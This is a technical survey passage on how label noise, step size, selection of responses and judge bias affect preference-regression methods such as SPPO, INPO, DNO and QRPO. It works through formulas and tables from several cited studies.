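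For a fixed number of verdicts, one pair on each of many prompts gives the lowest variance, because the pairs in a round-robin overlap. Two features of the pairwise loss also help:

- **Both orders.** Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that entering each comparison in both orders reduces the variance. With a single random order, about half of the pairs would pull twice as hard at the start and the rest would not pull at all.
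- **Both responses.** A one-sided method changes the probability of y and uses y′ only as an opponent. Calandriello and colleagues give a condition under which updating both responses has no greater variance. With binary labels this condition always holds at the start of a round, and their formula then implies that the variance is at most half as large.

### What a large step size does to the noise

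The gradient multiplies label noise by η, so the noise's variance grows with η². It multiplies the signal by η too, so a larger η does not by itself make the direction of the first step less reliable. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues divide their loss by η, which removes the factor from the first gradient. Optimisers that rescale gradients by their recent size have a similar effect.

η does change the distance to the target. With SPPO's η of 1,000, a standard error of 0.25, the worst case for four opponents with binary labels, becomes 250 units of log-ratio. INPO's experiments used a step size of 200, chosen from values between 10 and 500, so the target put every winner 100 units above its loser. If the true win rates are 0.6 and 0.4, the correct difference is 40.

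No policy could meet SPPO's targets for every response. When the estimated win rate is 0.6 or higher, the target log probability ratio is at least 100, so the response must become at least e¹⁰⁰ times more likely than under the old policy. Because the new probabilities must add up to one, responses that become this much more likely can make up at most one in e¹⁰⁰ of the old policy's output. A model could get near such targets only by memorising the particular responses in its training data.

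A pairwise target is easier to reach because the model can widen the gap between the winner and the loser by making the loser very unlikely. Wu and colleagues consider this a weakness, since a pairwise loss controls only the gap and the winner may not become more likely at all. SPPO instead gives each response its own target. Wu and colleagues think this matters most when there is only one pair per prompt, which is also when using a single comparison saves the most work.

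In practice, training probably stops long before the log-ratios come near their targets. If a gap moves from 0 to 5 when its target is 100, the gradient with respect to that gap shrinks by only 5%. Each pair then contributes an almost constant gradient, and the learning rate and number of steps determine how far the model moves. This may explain why such large step sizes work despite noisy labels, since the errors from thousands of labels can cancel before the model has fitted any of them individually.

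### What happens when training repeats the same labels

This cancellation depends on new labels. While the pushes are nearly constant, n passes over the same data multiply both the signal and the noise by n, whereas the same number of updates on new pairs would multiply the noise by only √n. With further passes, the model can also learn individual pairs and move each gap towards η/2 in favour of the recorded winner, which is the less popular response 40% of the time for a pair with P = 0.6.

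Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested an extreme case with three possible responses and one recorded comparison for each pair. The comparisons ranked a first, b second and c third. Training ran for 18,000 steps with nine randomly chosen comparisons per step, so it used each comparison about 54,000 times. The DPO policy always chose a, regardless of regularisation strength, because DPO's logarithmic loss has no finite best fit when one response wins every recorded comparison. The IPO policy stayed close to its uniform starting point when regularisation was strong (small η).

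IPO's finite target protects much less against overfitting when η is large. For these three verdicts, the exact IPO solution gives a, b and c probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at η = 1. At η = 10, a has 96%. If annotators were evenly divided on every pair, the correct probabilities would be one third each, and the model's strong preference for a would be due to chance. At the step sizes of SPPO and INPO, preventing overfitting therefore depends mostly on limiting the number of passes.

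Wu and colleagues set their learning-rate schedule for 18 passes over the data but carried forward the model from the end of the first pass. They also used new prompts in each round to prevent overfitting. Zhang and colleagues likewise used a new set of prompts for each of their three rounds.

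## Which steps turn sampling noise into systematic error?

Noise in an estimated win rate averages out if every training response has a target that is correct on average and the loss uses that target without first transforming it nonlinearly. Implementations often break one of these conditions, for example by comparing a response with itself, training only on the responses with the highest and lowest estimates in a group, applying a nonlinear function to the estimate, or estimating log Z from a few samples. The resulting errors do not average to zero, so adding prompts does not remove them.

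### Counting a response as its own opponent

Because SPPO counts each response as half a win against itself, a response that wins a share W of its K − 1 real comparisons has

P̂ − 1/2 = [(K − 1)/K] · (W − 1/2).

Comparing each sampled response with itself shrinks the centred win rate to half its size at K = 2 and to four fifths at K = 5. A response with a true win rate of 70% gets an average estimate of 60% with two samples and 66% with five. Some self-comparison is correct, because a response that the policy writes a quarter of the time should face itself in a quarter of its comparisons. But a language model almost never repeats a long response, so a weight of 1/K is far too large.

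This is the mildest of the four errors. The shrinkage is exactly equivalent to a smaller step size, so η = 1,000 acts like 800 at K = 5 and like 500 at K = 2, and the order of the responses stays the same. It becomes a problem when K varies, because prompts that lose a few responses to a filter get smaller updates just for having fewer responses, and an experiment that compares values of K at a fixed η also compares step sizes.

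Leaving out the tie and dividing by K − 1 solves the problem. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) leaves the response itself out of the estimate, but it adds an answer from GPT-4-Turbo to each group of five samples, so every sample has four opponents from the policy and one from a stronger model. In the first round, fewer than one sample in ten beat GPT-4-Turbo's answer, so an average sample would score about 0.42 under this formula instead of 0.50. Comparing two samples for the same prompt cancels most of that shift.

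### Training on the best and worst of K

Suppose five responses are equally good and every verdict is a coin flip. A round-robin has ten comparisons and therefore 1,024 equally likely outcomes. In 320 of them, one response wins all four of its comparisons (five possible winners, times 2⁶ outcomes for the other six comparisons). In 24 outcomes, every response wins exactly two. In the remaining 680, the best response wins three. The top response therefore wins on average

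(320 · 4 + 680 · 3 + 24 · 2) / 1,024 = 3.29

of its four comparisons, or 82%, although its true win rate is 50%. The bottom response wins 18%. With SPPO's self-tie, the two estimates become 76% and 24%, and at η = 1,000 the targets are about +258 and −258, where both should be zero. Larger groups help slowly. A normal approximation puts the top response at about 79% for eight responses and 74% for sixteen.

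Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, describe it as an upward bias in the observed performance of whichever candidate looks best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size. Leaving aside errors that a whole group shares, the best-looking of K candidates exceeds its true value on average by

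(1 − h²) · σ · κ_K.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured values, h² is the fraction of their variance that reflects true differences, and κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.16 for K = 5. If true win rates have a standard deviation of 0.15 and each estimate averages four binary labels, h² is about 0.28. The best-looking response then has a measured win rate of roughly 0.83 and a true one of 0.59. With soft labels whose variance is 0.09 per comparison, the two figures are about 0.75 and 0.62, so the overstatement falls by half. (These figures treat the errors within a group as independent, which a round-robin only approximates.)

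Training depends on the average target a response receives over all the times it is selected. Among equally good responses, each is as likely to finish last as first, so the false targets cancel and the best fit is still no change. But selection exaggerates real differences. Suppose one response beats each of four equally good others 55% of the time. It finishes first in about 26% of round-robins and last in about 15%. When it is selected, its recorded share of wins averages 59.4%, so selection nearly doubles its advantage, from 5 points to 9.4.

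Comparing the chosen responses with new opponents would correct this. After the round-robin has picked the best and worst responses, the policy writes several new ones, and the judge compares the two chosen responses only with these. The new verdicts did not affect the choice, so they average to the true win rates, which are both 50% in the coin-flip example. Asking new annotators about the old pairs would correct only part of the error, because the winner may also have met unusually weak opponents. Zrnic and Fithian offer a correction that needs no new data and allows for any dependence between candidates, but they designed it for drawing conclusions about a winner, and nobody seems to have adapted it to regression targets.

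New opponents cannot correct errors in the judge. Wu and colleagues used soft labels from PairRM, so their targets contain no coin-flip noise and the 82% figure overstates their problem. But the response with the highest PairRM score is more likely than the others to be one that PairRM overrates, and PairRM would still overrate it against any opponent.

### INPO's tournament

Selection still matters in INPO, even though the method doesn't estimate a win rate that could be overstated. This is because its constant target assumes that two responses are drawn independently from the policy and that a new judgment is made of which is better.

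In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran a tournament that began with eight responses in four pairs. The four winners competed among themselves until one remained, and so did the four losers. An eleventh comparison set the overall winner against the overall loser, and the pair went into training only if the winner won again. When the judge called a tie, the first response advanced.

This procedure invalidates the derivation because the overall winner comes from a better distribution than the policy's, the loser comes from a worse one, and the filter determines the final verdict in advance. Shuffling the order of the pair would not help, because strong responses would still be paired mostly with weak ones instead of typical ones.

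A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the policy produces two kinds of response, A and B, equally often. A beats B 60% of the time, and responses of the same kind are evenly matched. The true win rates are 0.55 and 0.45, so the log-ratios should differ by 0.1η. Independent pairs give exactly this difference, since A wins 60% of the mixed pairs and 0.6 · η/2 − 0.4 · η/2 = 0.1η. With sampled binary labels, the tournament puts an A on top and a B at the bottom in 42% of groups, and the reverse in 12%. The final comparison keeps 60% of the A-over-B pairs and 40% of the B-over-A pairs, so A is the winner in 84% of the mixed pairs that remain. The fitted difference is 0.34η, more than three times the correct value.

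A smaller step size would not undo this exaggeration, because its size depends on the strength of the preference. If A beat B 90% of the time, the correct difference would be 0.4η, and no way of selecting pairs could raise it above η/2. The tournament therefore inflates weak preferences far more than strong ones. Cyclic preferences are also a problem, because INPO's misleading pairs cancel only if every kind of pair appears as often as it would under independent sampling. INPO's benchmark scores are therefore evidence for the tournament procedure, but they provide little evidence about the loss that Zhang and colleagues analysed.

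*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee and Balcan, 2026) studies what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from pairs in which the chosen response is the best of N. If the rejected response is drawn independently, the learned scores keep the true ranking, but their sizes depend on N. If it is the worst of the same N responses, or a random one of them, in general no Bradley-Terry scores reproduce the data exactly, though the mismatch fades as N grows.

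### Passing the estimate through a curve

DNO takes the same exact update as SPPO and INPO but fits it with a different loss. Let r₁ and r₂ be the win rates of two responses against the current policy, h the difference between their log-ratios, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. DNO trains the model so that

σ(h/η) matches σ(r₁ − r₂),

and it measures the mismatch by cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities. Like squared error, cross-entropy tolerates noise in its target as long as the target is right on average. But the logistic function is curved, so an estimate of r₁ − r₂ that is right on average does not give a σ(r₁ − r₂) that is right on average.

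Let d be the true gap and v the variance of its estimate d̂. Expanding σ to second order gives

E[σ(d̂)] ≈ σ(d) + ½ · σ″(d) · v.

The second derivative σ″ is negative for positive gaps and positive for negative ones, so noise pulls the target towards one half. For small gaps, the noise shrinks the learned difference by a fraction of about v/4, where v is the variance of the estimated gap. If each response meets four separate opponents and the labels are binary, v is at most about 0.125. At that variance, a true gap of 0.2 should give a target of 0.550, but the noise lowers the average to 0.548. The learned difference shrinks by about 3%, which is small compared with the other errors.

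Rosset and colleagues did not train on this target. They consider it unrealistic to expect accurate win rates from a few binary verdicts, so their practical version sets the target to 1 for the better response of each pair, which turns the loss into that of DPO. A target of 1 overstates σ(r₁ − r₂). Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so σ(r₁ − r₂) is at most σ(1) ≈ 0.73, which it reaches when one response always wins and the other always loses.

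Rosset and colleagues get around this limit by multiplying the win rates and the KL penalty's coefficient by the same constant c, which leaves the ideal new policy unchanged but makes the target steeper. For σ(c · gap) to reach 0.99, c must be about 4.6 for a gap of 1, 9.2 for a gap of 0.5 and 23 for a gap of 0.2. Their error bound requires more data as c grows, so they keep only pairs with a large gap, for which a moderate c is enough.

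Rescaling would also make the curvature error serious for a model trained on the estimated target. With c = 10, the gap of 0.2 becomes 2 and the variance of 0.125 becomes 12.5. The second-order formula does not apply to noise this large, but if the errors are normally distributed, the average target is about 0.69 instead of the correct 0.88. The model would learn only about 40% of the correct difference.

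In practice, Rosset and colleagues filtered by ratings instead of win rates. GPT-4-Turbo scored the six candidates side by side on a six-point scale. A preferred response needed at least five points, and the rejected one had to score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the preferred response came from the model in training. Tsai and colleagues point out that a large gap in ratings is not a calibrated measure of the gap in win rate. The candidates for an easy prompt might beat one another about equally often and still get different scores. They did not measure how well the approximation holds, though changing the minimum gap made little difference to their benchmark results.

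A filter on measured gaps also brings back the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* analyzes a single candidate that is worse than the current one by an amount e, when the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. If the candidate passes only when it looks better, its measured value is too high by about 1.53e on average, so it appears better by 0.53e when it is actually worse by e. A stricter threshold lets fewer such candidates through, but those that pass have larger errors.

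Squared-error methods avoid the curve altogether, because they can fit h directly to η · (r₁ − r₂).

### Estimating log Z

The target for a single response contains log Z, and Z is the average of exp(η · r(y)) over the policy's responses. Wu and colleagues describe how to estimate it by drawing B new responses and comparing each with the K original ones, at a cost of K · B extra comparisons per prompt. If the win rates were exact, the sample average Ẑ would be correct on average, but its logarithm would be too low. Estimates of 0.5 and 1.5 average to 1, for example, while their logarithms average −0.14 instead of 0. For n samples the error is approximately

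E[log Ẑ] − log Z ≈ −Var(exp(η · r)) / (2nZ²).

Noise in the win rates causes an error in the opposite direction, because the exponential function magnifies upward errors more than downward ones. A normally distributed error with variance v multiplies each term by exp(η²v/2) on average. For v = 0.0625, the worst case with four binary labels, this factor is 1.03 at η = 1 but about 23 at η = 10. The two errors have different sources, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

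When the step size η is large, the estimate of log Z is far too low even with exact win rates. Suppose win rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and η is 1,000. The true log Z is about 993. With five samples, the largest win rate determines almost the whole estimate. That win rate averages 5/6, so the estimate averages about 832, and every target for that prompt would be too high by about 161 on average.

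In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) analyse the same problem for ordinary reward scores. They regress the log-ratio on a single response's reward, with a KL coefficient β that corresponds to 1/η. For rewards with a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate of Z takes about 10⁴⁰ samples. Most of Z comes from responses whose rewards are around ten standard deviations above the mean, and fewer than one response in 10²³ scores that high. An estimate whose standard deviation is no larger than Z itself would need about 3 × 10⁴³ samples.

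That figure does not apply to win rates, which cannot exceed 1. If win rates are evenly spread and the step size is still η = 10, estimating Z with a standard error of 10% takes about 400 exact win rates. At SPPO's η of 1,000, it takes about 50,000. These counts are much smaller than the earlier figure, but still far more than anyone would collect for one prompt.

INPO and DNO avoid the estimate by subtracting one response's equation from another's, which cancels log Z. As a result, training uses only the relative quality of the responses. Matrenok and colleagues object that a pairwise loss may lower the probability of one response even when both are better than what the model usually writes.

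Wu and colleagues use the constant η/2, which adds no noise but may be wrong. It is correct for large groups in which every preference is an independent coin flip. If the responses have a strict order and the better one always wins, log Z equals log[(e^η − 1)/η]. This is about 0.54 at η = 1, close to η/2, but nearly 1,000 at η = 1,000, where η/2 is too low by almost 500. They defend the constant as a baseline, a term that reinforcement learning algorithms subtract from every reward to reduce noise and that need not be exact. This argument holds at the start of a round if training uses all the sampled responses, because adding the same number to every target then leaves the average gradient unchanged. That is no longer guaranteed if training keeps only the best and worst responses.

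QRPO, the method of Matrenok and colleagues, changes the reward so that Z has a known value. It replaces each response's reward with its quantile, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. Whatever the original rewards looked like, as long as exact ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The partition function is therefore the same for every prompt:

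Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1).

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and log Z is 7.70, whereas SPPO's constant would be 5. With β = 1/η, the formula for Z is the same as the one Wu and colleagues derived for strictly ordered responses. The formulas match because a quantile is the win rate under a judge that always picks the response with the higher reward.

QRPO must estimate each quantile from a limited number of reference responses. The resulting noise does little harm because the quantile enters a squared loss without a nonlinear transformation. Matrenok and colleagues found that generating more reference responses improved results. QRPO's main restriction is that it needs a single score for each response, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. Win rates could supply that score, but training would then target a response's rank among the other responses, not how often it beats them.

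## Are a preference model's probabilities better targets than binary labels?

A soft label removes the randomness of a verdict, but the preference model's errors carry over to the regression target, and sampling more opponents does not reduce them. Soft labels are better targets than binary labels from the same preference model, but they are better than binary labels from people only while human verdicts are scarce.

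### When human verdicts overtake soft labels

Let p be a response's true win rate and Q the preference model's probability that the response beats a given opponent. The bias b is the average of Q over the policy minus p. The mean squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance, so with m opponents it is

b² + Var(Q)/m for soft labels, and p(1 − p)/m for binary labels from randomly drawn annotators.

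The human labels become more accurate when

m > [p(1 − p) − Var(Q)] / b².

The earlier response beats half of the policy's responses with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. If the preference model underestimates all of these probabilities by the same amount, the numerator is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15. Running a preference model takes little compute, so the last column of the table is for a soft estimate with unlimited opponents, whose only error is bias.

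| Size of the bias | Human verdicts needed if both use m opponents | Human verdicts needed if soft labels have unlimited opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 375 | 600 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 96 |
| 0.10 | 15 | 24 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 11 |

With four opponents, as in SPPO, soft labels are more accurate than binary labels unless the preference model's estimate of this win rate is off by more than 0.19. Soft labels are usually the better choice for a single response's target.

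Human labels compare more favorably with soft labels when training pools thousands of targets, because pooling averages out random noise but not the preference model's bias. Suppose the model puts the average win rate of long answers 0.05 too high. About 100 human verdicts on long answers estimate that average as accurately as any number of soft labels, and a training round contains far more comparisons than that. Human labels are therefore better for learning general tendencies, while soft labels are better for rare kinds of prompt, where there are few verdicts to average.

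A preference model's errors bias the policy only when many responses share them. If the model's probabilities for the two orders of a pair sum to one, its win rates average one half over the policy's responses, as the true win rates do. Its errors in win rate therefore average to zero, so it can overrate some responses only by underrating others. These errors cancel across prompts, much as noise does, if the overrated responses have nothing in common. But if the overrated responses are mostly long, the policy learns to write longer answers.

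Drawing a 0 or 1 from the preference model's own probability keeps the bias and adds noise. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, prove a general result about such labels. Any label Y between 0 and 1 with mean P satisfies

Var(Y) = P(1 − P) − E[Y(1 − Y)].

The last term is zero for binary labels and positive for all others, so binary labels have the largest variance of any bounded label with the right mean. Du and colleagues extend this to reward models, showing that for any fixed choice of comparisons, binary labels are the worst case for the policy that results from the fitted rewards, at least in large samples. The guarantee requires labels with the right mean, so it does not show that a biased preference model's probabilities are better than human verdicts.

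### Thresholding changes the game

Averaging thresholded labels can cause an error large enough to reverse an update. Suppose a response has three equally common opponents and beats them with probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. Its win rate is 0.47, so training should make it slightly less likely. Thresholding turns the three probabilities into 1, 1 and 0, which raises the win rate to 0.67. With η = 1, the target changes from −0.03 to +0.17, and the update makes the response more likely.

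Thresholding can also change the equilibrium. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.6. At equilibrium, all three responses must have a win rate of one half against the policy. If a, b and c are their probabilities under the policy, this requires 0.4b = 0.1c for A, 0.1c = 0.4a for B and 0.1a = 0.1b for C, so a = b = 1/6 and c = 2/3. After thresholding, A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, so the equilibrium becomes one third each. Under the true preferences, a policy that always answers A would beat that mixture 60% of the time.

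If one response beats every other by a majority, thresholding doesn't change the equilibrium, which is still to always give that response. But training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, so the strength of a preference matters even without a cycle. For two responses with a preference of 51% to 49%, online IPO should settle at a log-ratio difference of 0.01η. Thresholding the labels makes this difference fifty times as large, at 0.5η.

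### Soft labels in contrastive losses

Researchers first used soft labels mainly in losses that contrast a winner with a loser. Conservative DPO, for example, weights the DPO loss for each order of a pair by that order's probability. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* instead multiplies the difference between the two log-ratios by 2P − 1 inside the loss, where P is the preferred response's probability of winning. This factor is 1 for a unanimous preference and 0 for a tie, so evenly matched pairs don't affect training.

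The experiments also cover three versions of IPO's squared loss, which is closer to preference regression. The standard version uses thresholded labels and a target of η/2. The conservative version uses the soft target η · (P − 1/2), the one that preserves the correct win rates. The geometric version keeps the target at η/2 but weights the squared error by (2P − 1)².

All labels came from the token probabilities of PaLM 2-L, an older Google model. The same model then judged how often each trained model's answers beat reference answers written by PaLM 2-L:

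| Dataset | Thresholded | Soft target | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 20.4% | 19.7% | 21.9% |
| Helpful dialogue | 91.1% | 90.2% | 92.6% |
| Harmless dialogue | 80.4% | 81.9% | 87.2% |
| Everyday plans | 56.2% | 55.2% | 58.7% |
| Plans, few confident labels | 47.6% | 52.4% | 54.1% |
| Plans, mostly mild labels | 58.4% | 56.1% | 61.0% |

The soft target does better than the thresholded one on only two of the six datasets, which fits poorly with the argument that a correct average should help. Soft targets are smaller at the same η, so smaller updates may explain part of the result. The evaluation also counted a narrow win as a full win, as thresholding does.

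The geometric version scored best everywhere even though its targets do not match the win rates. At the start of training, a pair with P = 0.9 has 16 times as much influence on the update as a pair with P = 0.6 under the geometric loss, compared with 4 times under the soft target. Reducing the influence of mild preferences may help because a judge is most likely to get those wrong.

The choice of label matters more for preference regression than it appears to on standard datasets. The researchers found that most soft labels in popular datasets were between 0.95 and 1, where they are nearly the same as thresholded labels, so they had to construct pairs closer in quality for their experiments. Samples from a single policy are also likely to be closer in quality than the pairs in those datasets. In a test on fresh responses, with preference probabilities computed from the policy's own log-ratios,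 DPO with thresholded labels got worse while the geometric version improved.

### Reading a probability from a judge

Unlike PairRM, a general language model used as a judge normally writes a verdict. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three ways to get a soft label from such a judge: asking repeatedly and averaging the verdicts, asking for a number, or reading the probabilities of the two verdict tokens.

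None of these necessarily gives the preference function. If 60% of people prefer the first answer, a judge that predicts this share with full confidence could name the first answer every time. The probability of its verdict would then be near 1, although the preference function is 0.6.

Still, the probabilities contain information that the verdict loses. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared a judge's most probable judgment with the probability-weighted average of its possible judgments. They tested four judges, all now old, on two sets of human-labelled pairs. The average picked the preferred response more accurately in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored each answer separately, the average also reduced the squared error against the share of human votes on MT-Bench from 0.145 to 0.097.

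Written reasoning can destroy this information. When GPT-4o explained its reasoning before choosing between two answers, the standard deviation of its judgment on RewardBench fell from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanation determines the verdict before the model generates the verdict token, so the token's probability is close to a thresholded label. But leaving out the explanation is not always possible. The accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging, fell from 75% to 33% on MT-Bench when it had to choose without one.

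In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how far such probabilities are from a distribution of votes. The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash answering as randomly chosen personas, so the target was a simulated population. They calculated the reference share for each of 1,000 test pairs from ten votes. The table gives the mean squared error of two small judges.

| Source of the probability | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
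|---|---|---|
| Share of 10 repeated verdicts | 0.125 | 0.192 |
| Share of 30 repeated verdicts | 0.122 | 0.184 |
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| Token probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Training on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Training on 50,000 pairs with one vote each | 0.076 | 0.089 |

Tripling the number of repeated verdicts barely reduced the error, so most of it was bias. Temperature scaling worked much better. It divides the judge's log-odds by one constant, fitted on labelled pairs, which pulls overconfident probabilities towards one half. With a constant of 2, 0.95 becomes 0.81. For Gemma, temperature scaling gave about four fifths of the improvement that the best training method gave.

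The last two rows use the same number of votes. Judges trained on single votes received a reward of 1 minus the squared difference between their stated probability and the vote. On average, this reward is highest when a judge states the true share, for the same reason that noisy targets leave the best fit of a squared loss unchanged. Training on many pairs did better than training on repeated votes, but the difference may be partly due to the training method, because the single-vote judges learned by reinforcement learning and the others by imitation.

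These errors are large compared with those of human votes. The mean of n independent votes on a pair has an expected squared error of at most 0.25/n. Even after allowing for noise in the ten-vote reference, the mean of five new votes would be more accurate than the best judge in the table, and the mean of three would be more accurate than Gemma's token probabilities. The judge compares better with human votes when estimating a win rate, because errors that differ from one opponent to the next partly cancel.

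Many judges also give different answers when the two responses swap places. Qwen's values for the two orders should sum to one, but with raw token probabilities the sum was off by 0.34 on average. Averaging over both orders makes the sum one again, so a policy wins half of its comparisons with itself.

### Errors that calibration leaves in place

A judge is calibrated if, among all the pairs to which it assigns 0.7, the first response wins 70% of the time. A calibrated judge can still be wrong about individual pairs. Suppose that in half of those pairs the first response is long and wins 60% of the time, and in the other half it is short and wins 80% of the time. The judge is calibrated but biased toward long responses. If the policy then starts writing longer responses, and pairs with a long first response come to make up three quarters of the total, the true average falls to 65% and the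 judge is no longer calibrated.

Du and colleagues likewise note that when any procedure chooses which pairs to compare, errors that balance on the calibration pairs can become unbalanced on the chosen ones. Preference regression changes the pairs by updating the policy every round and, in many implementations, by keeping only the best and worst responses.

For binary verdicts, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting bias. If a response truly wins a share θ of its comparisons, the judge's expected win rate is

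θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀),

where q₁ is the fraction of true wins that the judge recognises and q₀ the fraction of true losses. If both are 0.8 for every response, a win rate of 0.6 becomes 0.56 and one of 0.5 stays the same. All centred win rates shrink by the same factor, which is equivalent to a smaller step size. A bias towards length is more harmful because it changes q₁ and q₀ in opposite directions. A long response with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 and a short one with the reverse would get win rates of 0.6 and 0.4, although both truly win half of their comparisons.

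One remedy is to estimate the judge's bias together with human preferences. Du and colleagues use one set of parameters to relate response features to human preferences, and a second set to describe how the judge departs from those preferences. A comparison is less informative about human preferences if changing either set would alter the judge's label in the same way. With one parameter of each kind, the information about the reward parameter when the bias is unknown is A − C²/D, where A is the information about the reward parameter if the bias is known, D is the corresponding information about the bias, and C measures their overlap. The method selects comparisons for which the remaining information is large, giving more weight to errors that would change the policy.

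The experiment used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, with 17 judges and small budgets of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Regret was defined as the loss from using the learned rewards instead of a reference fitted to separate human data. Taking the overlap into account when choosing comparisons reduced regret by 29%. Using human labels alone gave almost four times as much regret as adding randomly chosen judge labels and modelling their bias, so biased labels can be very useful when human labels are scarce. But the reward model had only two features, and all the methods predicted individual human choices with 57% to 58% accuracy.

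### Pulling similar responses towards a tie

PairRM's overconfidence affects SPPO directly. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, measured how similar the two training responses for each prompt were in meaning, using a small model that turns a text into a vector. Even for pairs with a similarity above 0.9, PairRM often gave win rates far from one half. Their method, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces the estimated win rate P̂ with

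1/2 + (1 − S) · (P̂ − 1/2),

where S is the similarity between the two responses, with negative values set to zero. At S = 0.9, a win rate of 0.8 becomes 0.53, and with SPPO's step size of 1,000 the target falls from 300 to 30. A second component adds a penalty that pushes the model's internal representations of the two responses apart.

Chen and colleagues tested each component on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 44.79% for SPPO, 46.16% with the adjusted targets, 45.20% with the penalty and 47.46% with both.

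The 1.4-point gain from adjusted targets is suggestive, but the experiment can't establish that similarity was the reason because it has no control that shrinks all targets equally. Answers from one model to one prompt usually resemble each other, so the adjustment shrinks nearly every target, as a smaller step size would. The SPPO baseline's results also match those of its released checkpoints, so differences between the two training setups may have contributed. The gain is also not much larger than other variation in the results, since changing only the model that measures similarity moved the full method's score between 46.9% and 47.7%.

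Similarity is also an imperfect sign of a tie. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can differ by only a minus sign, with one right and the other wrong. The researchers reply that their method then only weakens the update and never reverses it. This holds for a single pair, but weakening some preferences and not others can move the equilibrium. In the cycle above, suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.8 and C resembles neither. Applying the adjustment to each pair's preference lowers A's probability of beating B from 0.9 to 0.58, and C's share at equilibrium falls from 67% to 29%. This is an improvement if PairRM's 0.9 was a mistake, but it introduces an error if the 0.9 was right.

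Chen and colleagues prove that the adjusted preferences still define a game whose payoffs sum to one, so the usual convergence argument applies to that game. In the proof they adjust each pair's preference by that pair's similarity, but in the implementation they adjust a response's whole win rate by its similarity to one other response.

### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

A small set of human labels can remove a judge's bias without replacing the judge. The method, called prediction-powered inference, averages the judge's probabilities Q over many pairs and then adds its average error on a few pairs that also have a human label Z:

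estimate = mean of Q over N pairs + mean of (Z − Q) over n human-labelled pairs.

If both sets of pairs come from the same distribution, this estimate is correct on average, however poor the judge is. Its variance is Var(Q)/N + Var(Z − Q)/n. A cheap judge can score many pairs, which makes N large, so the second term dominates.

For the response that wins with probability 0.9 or 0.3, the win rate estimated from human labels alone has a variance of 0.24/n. A perfect judge that supplies probabilities reduces this to 0.15/n, which comes from the randomness of the human votes. If the judge supplies sampled binary labels instead, their randomness adds another 0.15/n, and the total of 0.30/n is higher than the variance without the judge. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, that binary judge labels leave an extra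 noise term in the correction, while exact probabilities can reach the lowest possible variance if the judge's probabilities approach those of people.

In practice, adding a model's judgments moderately reduces the number of human annotations needed. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) combined 30 human annotations of search results with judgments from Claude 3 Sonnet and cut the standard error of a ranking measure by 21%. Achieving the same reduction with human annotations alone would have taken nearly 20 more.

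Correcting a benchmark score is also much easier than correcting training targets. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates one corrected win rate for each pair of models, using 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes per pair and human labels for a tenth of them. A round of SPPO needs a win rate for two responses to each of about 20,000 prompts. Collecting 40 human labels for each win rate would be impractical, so the correction has to apply to the training loss as a whole.

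Xia and colleagues do this for DPO. They compute the loss on all pairs with the judge's labels, estimate on the human-labelled pairs how much the judge's labels change the loss, and subtract that change. The same correction can be applied to a pairwise squared loss. If h is the first response's log-ratio minus the second's, the correction adds 2ηh(Q − Z) for each human-labelled pair, apart from a constant. This lowers h where the judge rated the first response too highly. The term alone has no minimum, so a model that memorised the few human-labelled pairs could reduce the loss without limit. If another model wrote the responses, the human-labelled pairs also need new weights, since the correction assumes that these pairs are typical of the current policy.

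In the summarisation experiment, the trusted labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5 instead of people. The judge was a small model with an added preference for long summaries, and it agreed with the trusted labels 63% of the time. When 20% of the data had trusted labels, ordinary DPO on the mixture of labels beat reference summaries 71.8% of the time, according to Haiku, and the corrected version beat them 74.6% of the time. Training on trusted labels alone reached 81.6%, so the correction closed a little under a third of the gap between ordinary DPO and trusted-only training. With only 5% trusted labels, the correction raised the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5%.

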